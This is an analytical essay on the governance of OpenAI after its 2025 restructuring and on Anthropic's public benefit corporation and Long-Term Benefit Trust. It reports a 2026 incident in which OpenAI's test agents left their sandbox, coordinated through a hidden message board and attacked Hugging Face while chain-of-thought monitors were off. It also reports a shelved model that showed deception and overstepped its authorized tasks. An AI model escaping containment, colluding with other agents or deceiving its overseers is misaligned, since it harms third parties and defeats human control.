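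Hedley and Whitmer had opposed the original plan and still thought the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but they judged it a substantial improvement. Under the December 2024 proposal, the nonprofit would have had no special power over safety. Hedley told Obsolete that the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases were "silver linings". Todor Markov, another former employee, said the result was better than he had expected, partly because the attorneys general could still enforce the Foundation directors' duty to the mission.

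Much of this disagreement comes from comparing the deal with different baselines. It is clearly better than the December 2024 plan, but the public lost a lot compared with the structure OpenAI had from 2019. The nonprofit used to manage the business directly and had reserved the right to govern AGI once OpenAI built it. Its control over AGI is now limited to its safety powers and its choice of directors. Still, Not For Private Gain suggested that oversight might increase in practice. Attorneys general could always have supervised the old nonprofit closely, but OpenAI now has to meet with them on a schedule and keep specific promises.

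The critics' objection to the price is weaker. Aguilar and Bracy of EyesOnOpenAI wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the Foundation received fair value. But Jennings's office had hired Moelis to analyze the transaction, and fairness to the Foundation was one of her three stated concerns. Her announcement did not include the analysis, so the public has to trust its conclusion.

In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to reopen the deal, citing evidence from Musk's trial that Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) described as pointing to potential governance failures. Bonta can't end the agreement alone, because paragraph 27 requires both parties' consent, and ending it would release OpenAI from its promises. He would do better to keep it in force and use paragraph 22. If the trial showed that OpenAI had withheld facts that mattered to his review, he could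 threaten to challenge the restructuring and ask for stronger terms, such as the PBC's signature or a paid monitor. If OpenAI had already told his office about those facts in 2025, he would have little leverage until it broke an existing term.

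## How OpenAI has carried out the conditions in their first year

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, has given the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. On 12 May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for more data had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a September audit of OpenAI's compliance with the restructuring conditions.

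Kolter's testimony is evidence that the committee doesn't approve everything, since he was under oath and in a position to know. But the quoted passages don't identify the models or give dates or reasons. The committee was already reviewing models before October 2025, so it may have made one or both requests before the conditions existed. Kolter also didn't describe an order that the PBC wanted to resist. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to be worth contesting.

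### The Hugging Face incident

Kolter was talking about models being prepared for release, but two months later, a model that OpenAI never planned to release caused the company's most serious known safety failure of the year.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents that should have been working offline and separately from one another got onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was happening. The table combines OpenAI's account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with dates from the audit and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covered OpenAI's technical report.

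| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to agents using the board, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
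| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after making repairs |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, begin stopping the evaluation and connect its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

Two groups of employees had therefore seen the message board before the July crash. Yet OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The leaders treated the problem as a security fault, fixed it and restarted the tests. The company conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

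OpenAI was also not watching the agents closely. It has software that reads a model's chain of thought, the working notes the model writes as it reasons, and flags signs of misbehavior. According to Not For Private Gain, the company acknowledged that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI (2026) explained, when it first disclosed the incident, that it had also switched off the safeguards it puts on released models to measure the full hacking ability of the models being tested. This was reasonable for that purpose, but it made monitoring more important. When OpenAI later ran monitors over the records of a training run that had helped produce the research model, it found that cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common as the run went on.

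Accounts differ on who discovered the attack. OpenAI first said that its own security team had found the unusual activity, and according to its August timeline, an internal alert started the investigation on 19 July. Hugging Face had made the attack public three days earlier. The California Department of Justice alleged in November that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. By either account, OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents were attacking another company.

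### The committee's part before and after

There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee knew about the message board before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about any of the earlier failures. If the warnings did not reach the leaders handling the July crash, they probably did not reach the committee's part-time directors either.

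More is public about the weeks that followed. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the incident under the committee's oversight and regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and how much they slowed research. These statements show that the company kept the committee informed, but not whether the committee demanded anything that management had not already decided to do.

The committee's best-known power, to halt a model's release, would have been little use here because OpenAI was never going to release this model. To prevent the attack, the committee would have needed to use its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models, perhaps by requiring monitors to run on every dangerous evaluation. That authority depends on a contract that outsiders haven't seen.

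The incident is also weak evidence that anyone broke the mission-only rule. That rule governs what directors may consider, and the people who let the evaluation continue in June were on-call staff. An attorney general would have to show that directors had approved the testing arrangements, or left them in place, to save money or time. The incident is much stronger evidence that OpenAI's safety practices were poor than that it breached a condition.

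Afterward OpenAI made real sacrifices. It locked away the research model, delayed some of its largest training runs and used more computing power for monitoring. In September Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that the company would slow down (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). The conditions may have encouraged these steps, but OpenAI was also under pressure from many other sources. Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley, who called its handling of the test "reckless", had opened an inquiry (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

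### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

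This is the clearest case in the first year of OpenAI giving up a planned release for safety reasons, which is how the mission-only rule is meant to work. It would also have been a sensible business decision, because customers don't want a model that deceives them and a second major incident so soon after the first would have been very expensive. The delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. That month, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

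Public information doesn't clearly show what part the committee played in the decision. Jain works for the company, and the standards she cited were the company's own. The committee may have asked the questions that led to the delay, as Kolter said it had done with other models, or it may have heard about the decision after management had made it. If management is careful without prompting, the public is safer for now, but an attorney general learns little about whether the committee would act when management is not careful.

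### The September audit

Two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, wrote the audit for Not For Private Gain. They reviewed and rated each condition separately.

| Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | Headquarters in California; control through Class N stock; unchanged mission; publication of the Charter; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant (8) | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets held in California; the Foundation's approval of major changes; the committee's role and approval right; its chair's separation from the PBC's board; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; directors' training |
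| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | The mission-only rule; staff and resources for the Foundation; an independent majority on the PBC's board |
| Compliance uncertain (1) | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined (2) | A second Foundation-only director; the annual report |

The groups are critics of OpenAI and regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public. Tyler Whitmer, who co-wrote the audit, helped lead the campaign against the original plan. Even so, the groups did not rate OpenAI plainly noncompliant on anything, and they gave it credit for Kolter's two delays.

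The middle ratings reflect a lack of public information more than OpenAI's conduct. "Presumed compliant" generally means that the groups had seen no sign of a breach, but OpenAI could breach many of these conditions without the public finding out. For example, nobody outside the company would know if the PBC had stopped sending Kolter its board papers.

Some of the "potentially noncompliant" ratings are better supported than others. On the mission-only rule, the groups accepted that the PBC's certificate contains the required clause and based their doubts on the year's incidents, but those incidents do not show what any director considered. The groups had stronger evidence on staffing. They also noted that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so it still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

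OpenAI describes its governance much more favorably, claiming "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" in its account of its structure. That account describes the Foundation's formal powers but gives no examples of the Foundation using them.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition published its *OpenAI Report Card* around the deal's first anniversary. The coalition judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also said that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and dismantled safety teams since the deal.

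The safety grade has two problems. The certificate that defines the Foundation's legal purpose did not change in the restructuring, so the audit was right to rate the mission condition as met. Also, one of the four dissolved teams the coalition counted was the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in May 2024, well before the conditions existed. The coalition has a stronger case with the Preparedness team, which it reported was dissolved just before the Hugging Face incident. No condition requires OpenAI to keep a particular team, but losing one that studied severe risks gave the committee more reason to have its own staff.

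### Who works for the committee

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found that the announced hires were for grantmaking and general operations, and saw no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the PBC. The Foundation also had no chief executive. That autumn, its home page listed three priority programs, in life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. All three concern the Foundation's charitable work rather than its control of the company.

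Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, confirmed this division of labor at the Musk trial. When lawyers asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation doesn't need its own research laboratory, but the conditions make its committee responsible for checking whether the PBC ensures safety, and Taylor's answer didn't mention that responsibility.

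The committee lacks staff even though the Foundation can afford to hire them. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion on its programs within a year, and a dozen experts would cost a tiny fraction of that. The PBC also has to provide reasonable help for free. PBC employees may already support the committee under this arrangement, but OpenAI hasn't published the agreement. These employees would know the company well, but they would be checking the work of their own managers.

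A committee without staff depends heavily on what the company's employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed OpenAI's norms as they stood. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right about their former colleagues' fear, the committee is less likely to hear about future incidents like the message board.

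The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but it did not. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR among four outside organizations that would assess the company's models and safeguards from within. These assessors can publish their findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. They may give the committee a second source of information, but no restructuring condition requires OpenAI to keep them.

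### Two boards with mostly the same directors

OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second Foundation director, besides Kolter, was independent of the PBC's board. It met this condition on 9 September 2026, seven weeks early, by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI years earlier. Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

Christiano was not an obvious choice for a company that wanted a quiet board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15% over the next three years, and he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior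 and results".

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition thought Christiano's appointment to the committee looked like public relations because it came soon after the Hugging Face incident. The coalition may be right, but OpenAI's motive does not affect whether it met the condition, and Christiano has technical knowledge that the committee badly needed.

The appointment did little to separate the boards. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggested that a director would give up a seat at the PBC. Instead, it added a new person. In July it had also appointed two executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. The Foundation's board therefore grew from eight directors to eleven, and the number with divided duties, because they also sit on the PBC's board, rose from seven to nine. The share who serve only the Foundation rose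 slightly, from one in eight to two in eleven.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and make sure the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards learn about problems sooner than outsiders would. But the overlap works less well when the mission and commercial success conflict, which is when the Foundation's control matters most.

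Before Christiano joined, six of the ten directors also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer. Vélez and Vince run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that buy from OpenAI. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-center fund. Altman has invested in several companies that deal with OpenAI. That leaves three of the nine directors on both boards without such ties.

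Whether OpenAI has broken the condition on independent directors depends on which of the directors' ties count. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the PBC has a large independent majority under a narrow test. If every tie on the list disqualified a director, it would have no independent majority. The PBC's board decides who is independent, but it has not published the standard it uses. A modest contract with a large bank probably wouldn't sway the bank's chief executive, but a company built on OpenAI's models has much more at stake in the timing of their release.

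The coalition also alleged a pattern of self-dealing. Its main example was a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the California MOU, while Altman, D'Angelo and Greg Brockman personally held Cerebras shares. It cited Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell OpenAI power. Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* reports that Altman testified he had stepped out of key discussions with companies in which he had invested. Delaware law does not forbid such deals outright, as the Kirby Foundation's share exchange showed, so the shareholdings give a regulator good reason to ask for the minutes but don't prove wrongdoing.

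### The annual report

The PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was due around the end of October 2026.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the mission report. Its *Safety* page, which lists safety announcements, shows no such report among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. The closest match is a community safety report of 30 October, which OpenAI published together with new protections for teenagers. There was still no public sign of a mission report in early December, although OpenAI could have posted one somewhere less prominent.

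If OpenAI has published nothing, this would be the easiest breach to prove. The company might argue that "annually" allows it to report after the year ends, as companies do with their accounts. That argument would excuse a delay of weeks more easily than one of many months. An attorney general would probably start with a letter, and a court could order the PBC to publish.

Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover eight topics. These included when the committee had used its powers, how it had learned of safety incidents, and how much staff and money it had, in figures comparable from year to year. Another was what OpenAI had done to prepare for its Charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. Altman had recently said that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he believes that,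 OpenAI should already know how it would decide whether a rival qualified and what help it would offer.

### What remains secret

Much of the uncertainty in this record exists because OpenAI has kept private a few documents that it could publish. Two of these, the contract that gives the committee its approval right over the PBC's safety decisions and the nonprofit board's September 2024 resolution, should together show whether the committee could have controlled the research that led to the Hugging Face incident. Another is the agreement on staff and resources.

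The attorneys general can see more than the public can, but the dates and content of their meetings with OpenAI are not public. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI mentioned its escaping agents at a meeting in May or June. Whether it did would be a good test of its promise to provide "timely information about its operations". California's complaint gives some reason for doubt. The state alleged that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

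Members of Congress have had similar trouble. Hawley complained that OpenAI's report on the incident "redacted many important details". Rep. Casar wrote in a letter that the company's answers to his questions were insufficient because OpenAI had not released the agents' logs.

OpenAI has fair reasons to withhold some of this. Logs of a successful attack could help other attackers, and executives may speak more openly to a regulator in private. Neither reason applies to the wording of a contract about who can approve what, or to the number of times the committee has asked for a delay.

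### Requests to reopen the deal

In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal. According to Economic Security Project, the coalition wanted him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and make sure the nonprofit received what it was owed before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The coalition also asked him to examine whether the Foundation's governance, and its compliance with the California MOU, provided independent oversight and enough protection against conflicts of interest.

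The coalition relied partly on text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, which it thought raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It also believed the trial record showed poor accounting for the nonprofit's assets. Orson Aguilar, a coalition member, said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta during his review.

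A new valuation would be hard to use against OpenAI. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and, by Not For Private Gain's estimate, at least $190 billion after investors put in more money in March 2026. That increase doesn't show that the Foundation received too little, because the Foundation shared in the gain. The coalition would need evidence that the 26% share was too small given the facts available in October 2025.

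Its second request is much smaller. Bonta could examine the Foundation's governance without reopening anything, because the California MOU already entitles him to the committee's contract and to regular meetings with the people who run both organizations. By early December he had not publicly granted either request. His office sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident, but it did so under other laws.

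## Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

California and Delaware could demand conditions from OpenAI because it had begun as a charity. Most AI companies have no charity behind them, although the leading ones all claim to benefit humanity, as Lévesque (2026) pointed out in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. Google DeepMind, for example, describes its mission that way but belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company.

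Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to build some protection into a for-profit company. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has the right to elect most of its directors. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. That day, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* who "actually gets to say no" when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission.

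### What Delaware requires of directors

The Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's certificate names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

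Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who spend money on outsiders are supposed to expect some eventual advantage to shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to. If Anthropic held back a profitable model because it was dangerous, a shareholder who lost money would have little chance of winning a lawsuit. This protection is useful, but the statute offers much less to someone who thinks the directors were not careful enough.

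Section 365 doesn't specify how directors should weigh the three interests. It treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the safety tests, discussed them and released the model anyway would almost always pass. Owning stock, even a large amount, does not create a conflict under this test unless it would in an ordinary company. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders had about 240 million shares before the listing, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The two on the board can still count as disinterested when they decide whether to release a model.

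The directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve. A person harmed by an Anthropic model might sue over the injury under other laws, but could not sue the directors for giving humanity too little weight. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the corporate form makes directors accountable only to shareholders, and it created the trust partly for that reason.

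The statute also requires the company to report at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring them and assesses its own success. Only the shareholders have to receive the report, and no outsider has to check it.

Anthropic has promised to do more than this. It published a *2026 Public Benefit Report* and plans to issue one every year. The report covers five goals, one of which is for AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law", and ends with comments from the trust. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. But Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own progress, so readers still have to rely on the company's word for much of what the report says.

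### The $2 million lawsuit

Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, owning $2 million in shares is also enough.

The listing therefore greatly reduced the shareholding needed to sue Anthropic's directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company. On that figure, the 2% required before the listing would be roughly 340 million shares, worth about $28 billion at the offer price of $83. Even a co-founder with 240 million shares could not have sued alone. Now about 24,100 shares are enough at the offer price. The court uses the market value on the day the suit begins, so about 22,500 shares would be enough at $88.91, the closing price on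 the second day of trading. Shareholders can also combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough at the offer price.

If a group of shareholders like this believed that Anthropic's board had released a dangerous model to meet a revenue target, they could sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery. If the case survived a motion to dismiss, they could obtain internal documents and question the directors under oath. If they showed that the board had ignored the public benefit altogether, or that some directors had a serious conflict of interest, a judge could declare a breach and might order the board to reconsider or to stop what it was doing. There is hardly any case law on the balancing duty, so nobody knows how far a judge would go.

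The shareholders could not get the judge to strike a different balance just because it would be safer. They would also be unlikely to recover damages from the directors. Under section 365, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for lesser faults, and most do. If the shareholders sued on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, any money would go to Anthropic.

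A derivative plaintiff must also have owned shares when the company made the disputed decision, or have inherited them by law from someone who did. People who bought shares in the public offering can't bring such a suit over anything Anthropic did before the offering.

For many purposes, a smaller shareholder's more practical right is to inspect some corporate records. Delaware allows this for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and most shareholders need no minimum holding. The legislature narrowed the right in 2025, mainly to formal documents such as board minutes, but those could still show whether the directors had discussed a model's risks before its release.

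A shareholder who thinks Anthropic is too cautious can sue under the same rules, because the directors must also balance financial interests. Someone who has put $2 million into a company is at least as likely to complain about lost profits as about safety. An advocacy group could buy enough shares to sue over safety, but it would be using a right that the legislature gave to investors.

### How easily a company can stop being one

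Delaware used to make it fairly hard for a public benefit corporation to give up that status. Under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), a company needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a public benefit corporation or to stop being one. In 2020 the legislature removed both requirements. A company can now normally drop the status by amending its certificate of incorporation in the ordinary way, which requires a proposal from the board and approval by holders of a simple majority of the voting stock.

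Since the reform, the statute alone gives the public benefit no more protection than most other clauses in a company's certificate. A company that wants to make its status harder to drop can write a higher threshold into its certificate. There was a reasonable argument for the reform, because investors are more willing to try an unusual legal form if they can get out of it, so more companies may adopt one.

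Elon Musk's company xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the public benefit corporation. By May 2024, a few months after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose, xAI had ended that status. Delaware's 2020 reform had no bearing on the change, because xAI came under Nevada law, and a two-thirds rule means little in a company that one person dominates. xAI did not have to notify any attorney general in advance, and the public learned of the change more than a year later, when CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025.

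### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic announced its trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees pursue a stated purpose instead of serving named beneficiaries. That purpose matches the public benefit in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation.

Like a charitable trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust serves a purpose, but it holds very little property. Its one important asset is Anthropic's Class T stock, a single share that lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors but carries no right to profits and can't be used in general shareholder votes. Anthropic phased in the power to elect directors over time and as it raised more money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven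 directors since February 2026. One of the four seats has an additional approval requirement, so the trustees can fill only three entirely at their own discretion.

The trust has five seats for trustees, four of which were filled when Anthropic applied to list its shares. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic has said that trustees have no financial stake in the company and that they choose new trustees in consultation with it. Trustees serve one-year terms, and a majority of their colleagues can reappoint them any number of times, so a trustee who disagrees with the rest can lose the seat within a year.

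The trustees are distinguished people, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can take advice, and they don't need to run safety tests to choose good directors, but they do need to recognize when those directors are getting a technical decision badly wrong.

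The trustees have no direct say over Claude, and Anthropic's listing documents deny them authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops found a more limited power in Anthropic's pre-listing certificate. It required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumed that the trust would then try to stop those actions through its directors.

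That only works if the trust has filled its seats. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board in April 2026 as the trust's fourth director, but Jay Kreps resigned from another of the trust's seats in May. The trust had not replaced him by early October, so for those five months its directors held three of the six occupied seats, and the certificate let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. Although the trust had the right to a majority for most of 2026, its directors had made up a majority for only a few weeks by October.

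### Who can override the trust, and who can enforce it

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and gave itself ways to change it. According to the Harvard forum's account, the trustees can agree on a change with Anthropic's board or with the other shareholders. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The majority required rises as the trust gains power.

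Critics disliked this last route, particularly because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders opposed. Anthropic largely answered the objection about secrecy on 26 October 2026, when it filed the trust agreement with its application to list its shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The objection about power remained, as Mowshowitz read the new arrangements as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

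Employees may be a weak second check when combined with the founders, even though many joined Anthropic because of its mission. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to bring Sam Altman back. Employees with valuable shares have a good reason to oppose trustees who want to slow the company down. Anthropic's employees also lose their special voting stock if they leave to join a competitor, so some of the people best placed to criticize the company lose their vote.

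The trust is even less like a charity in how it is enforced. The trust agreement lets both Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough sue to enforce the trust. Lawmakers and courts allow purpose trusts on the understanding that somebody can hold the trustees to the purpose. Here that right belongs to the company the trustees oversee and the investors whose influence they are supposed to limit.

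If the trustees carelessly elected whichever directors the founders suggested, Anthropic would have no reason to sue them, and most large investors would probably be content. If the trustees instead chose directors who stopped a lucrative release, the company and its investors would have both a motive and the right to sue, and could argue that the trustees had failed to balance commercial success against the mission. The trustees might well win, but they would have to defend themselves only if they had been cautious.

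With a charity, the attorney general could act in either case. Delaware's attorney general probably could not do the same with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A charitable trust must serve only charitable purposes, and this one exists to help a profit-making company balance its shareholders' interests with everyone else's. An attorney general might argue that a trust for the long-term benefit of humanity is charitable whatever its founders call it, but that case would be novel, and the trust has almost no property to protect. A dissenting trustee could probably ask the Court of Chancery for help, but might lose the seat soon afterward.

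The trust could not easily sue Anthropic's directors either. Its one Class T share is far less than 2% of the company and is very unlikely to be worth $2 million, since it carries no right to profits. The trustees would have to find ordinary shareholders to bring a claim about the balancing duty. OpenAI's Foundation does not have this problem, because it held about 26% of the PBC when OpenAI restructured.

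Anthropic's arrangement is better than supervision by an attorney general in one respect, because the trustees don't need to prove that anyone broke the law. If they lose confidence in the directors they appointed, they can replace them, possibly before a model is released, whereas an attorney general has to gather evidence and persuade a judge. Determined trustees could therefore do more than an attorney general, and sooner. But if the trustees don't act, there is no public official to act in their place.

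### What the listing changed

Anthropic described its governance as "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all the shares | Yes |
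| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's Class N shares have no connection with OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives the Foundation control of the PBC.

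The founders gained the most formal power. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors and holders of preferred stock, the kind usually sold to venture investors, elected one. The founders' Class F share now lets them choose all three directors and decide nearly everything else that goes to a general vote. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

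The founders have to act together, and if most of them can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, shareholders would then elect directors in three groups for three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust's share has no expiry date, so its relative importance should grow as the founders leave.

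In the meantime, the founders have enough votes to meet Delaware's default requirement for dropping public benefit status. They could not do it alone, because the board must propose the change first and the trust can elect most of the board. Blocking this change through the directors it elects may be the trust's most useful power, and a director needs no technical knowledge to exercise it. It depends on the trustees choosing directors who would refuse, and on nobody overriding the trust beforehand. KSL reported that Anthropic had also planned for the Class T share ceasing to exist or passing to someone not committed to its mission. The directors would then still have to follow the provisions about its public benefit purpose, but no trustee would be choosing directors to make sure they did.

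Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which need not have an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, so Amodei hears in advance about changes to the body meant to oversee the company. She can't veto them, but this is a strange use of an exemption that applies only because the trust controls the board.

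The share structure protects the directors from pressure by ordinary investors, and by Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the offering. Anthropic's contracts can still put pressure on the directors. Google can make its funding depend on revenue targets, and $10 billion of that funding was still available after the offering. Zinner put the company's total commitments, nearly all for computing, at roughly $900 billion. A long delay to an important model could reduce the money available to meet those commitments. Zinner added that having contractual rights does not show that suppliers have used them to pressure Anthropic. But suppliers may not need to, since any competent board would take the targets into account.

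### The promise to pause

The best test of this structure so far came in February 2026, nine months before the listing. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safety measures in place. This was one of the most demanding promises any AI company had made, because it applied regardless of what competitors did.

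In the third version of the policy, Anthropic withdrew that unilateral commitment. It separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the strictest measures in the second category. It promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It still said it would delay development in some circumstances, but only if it was ahead of its competitors and the danger was serious.

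Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and a co-founder, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that the science of testing models was less clear than it had hoped in 2023, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

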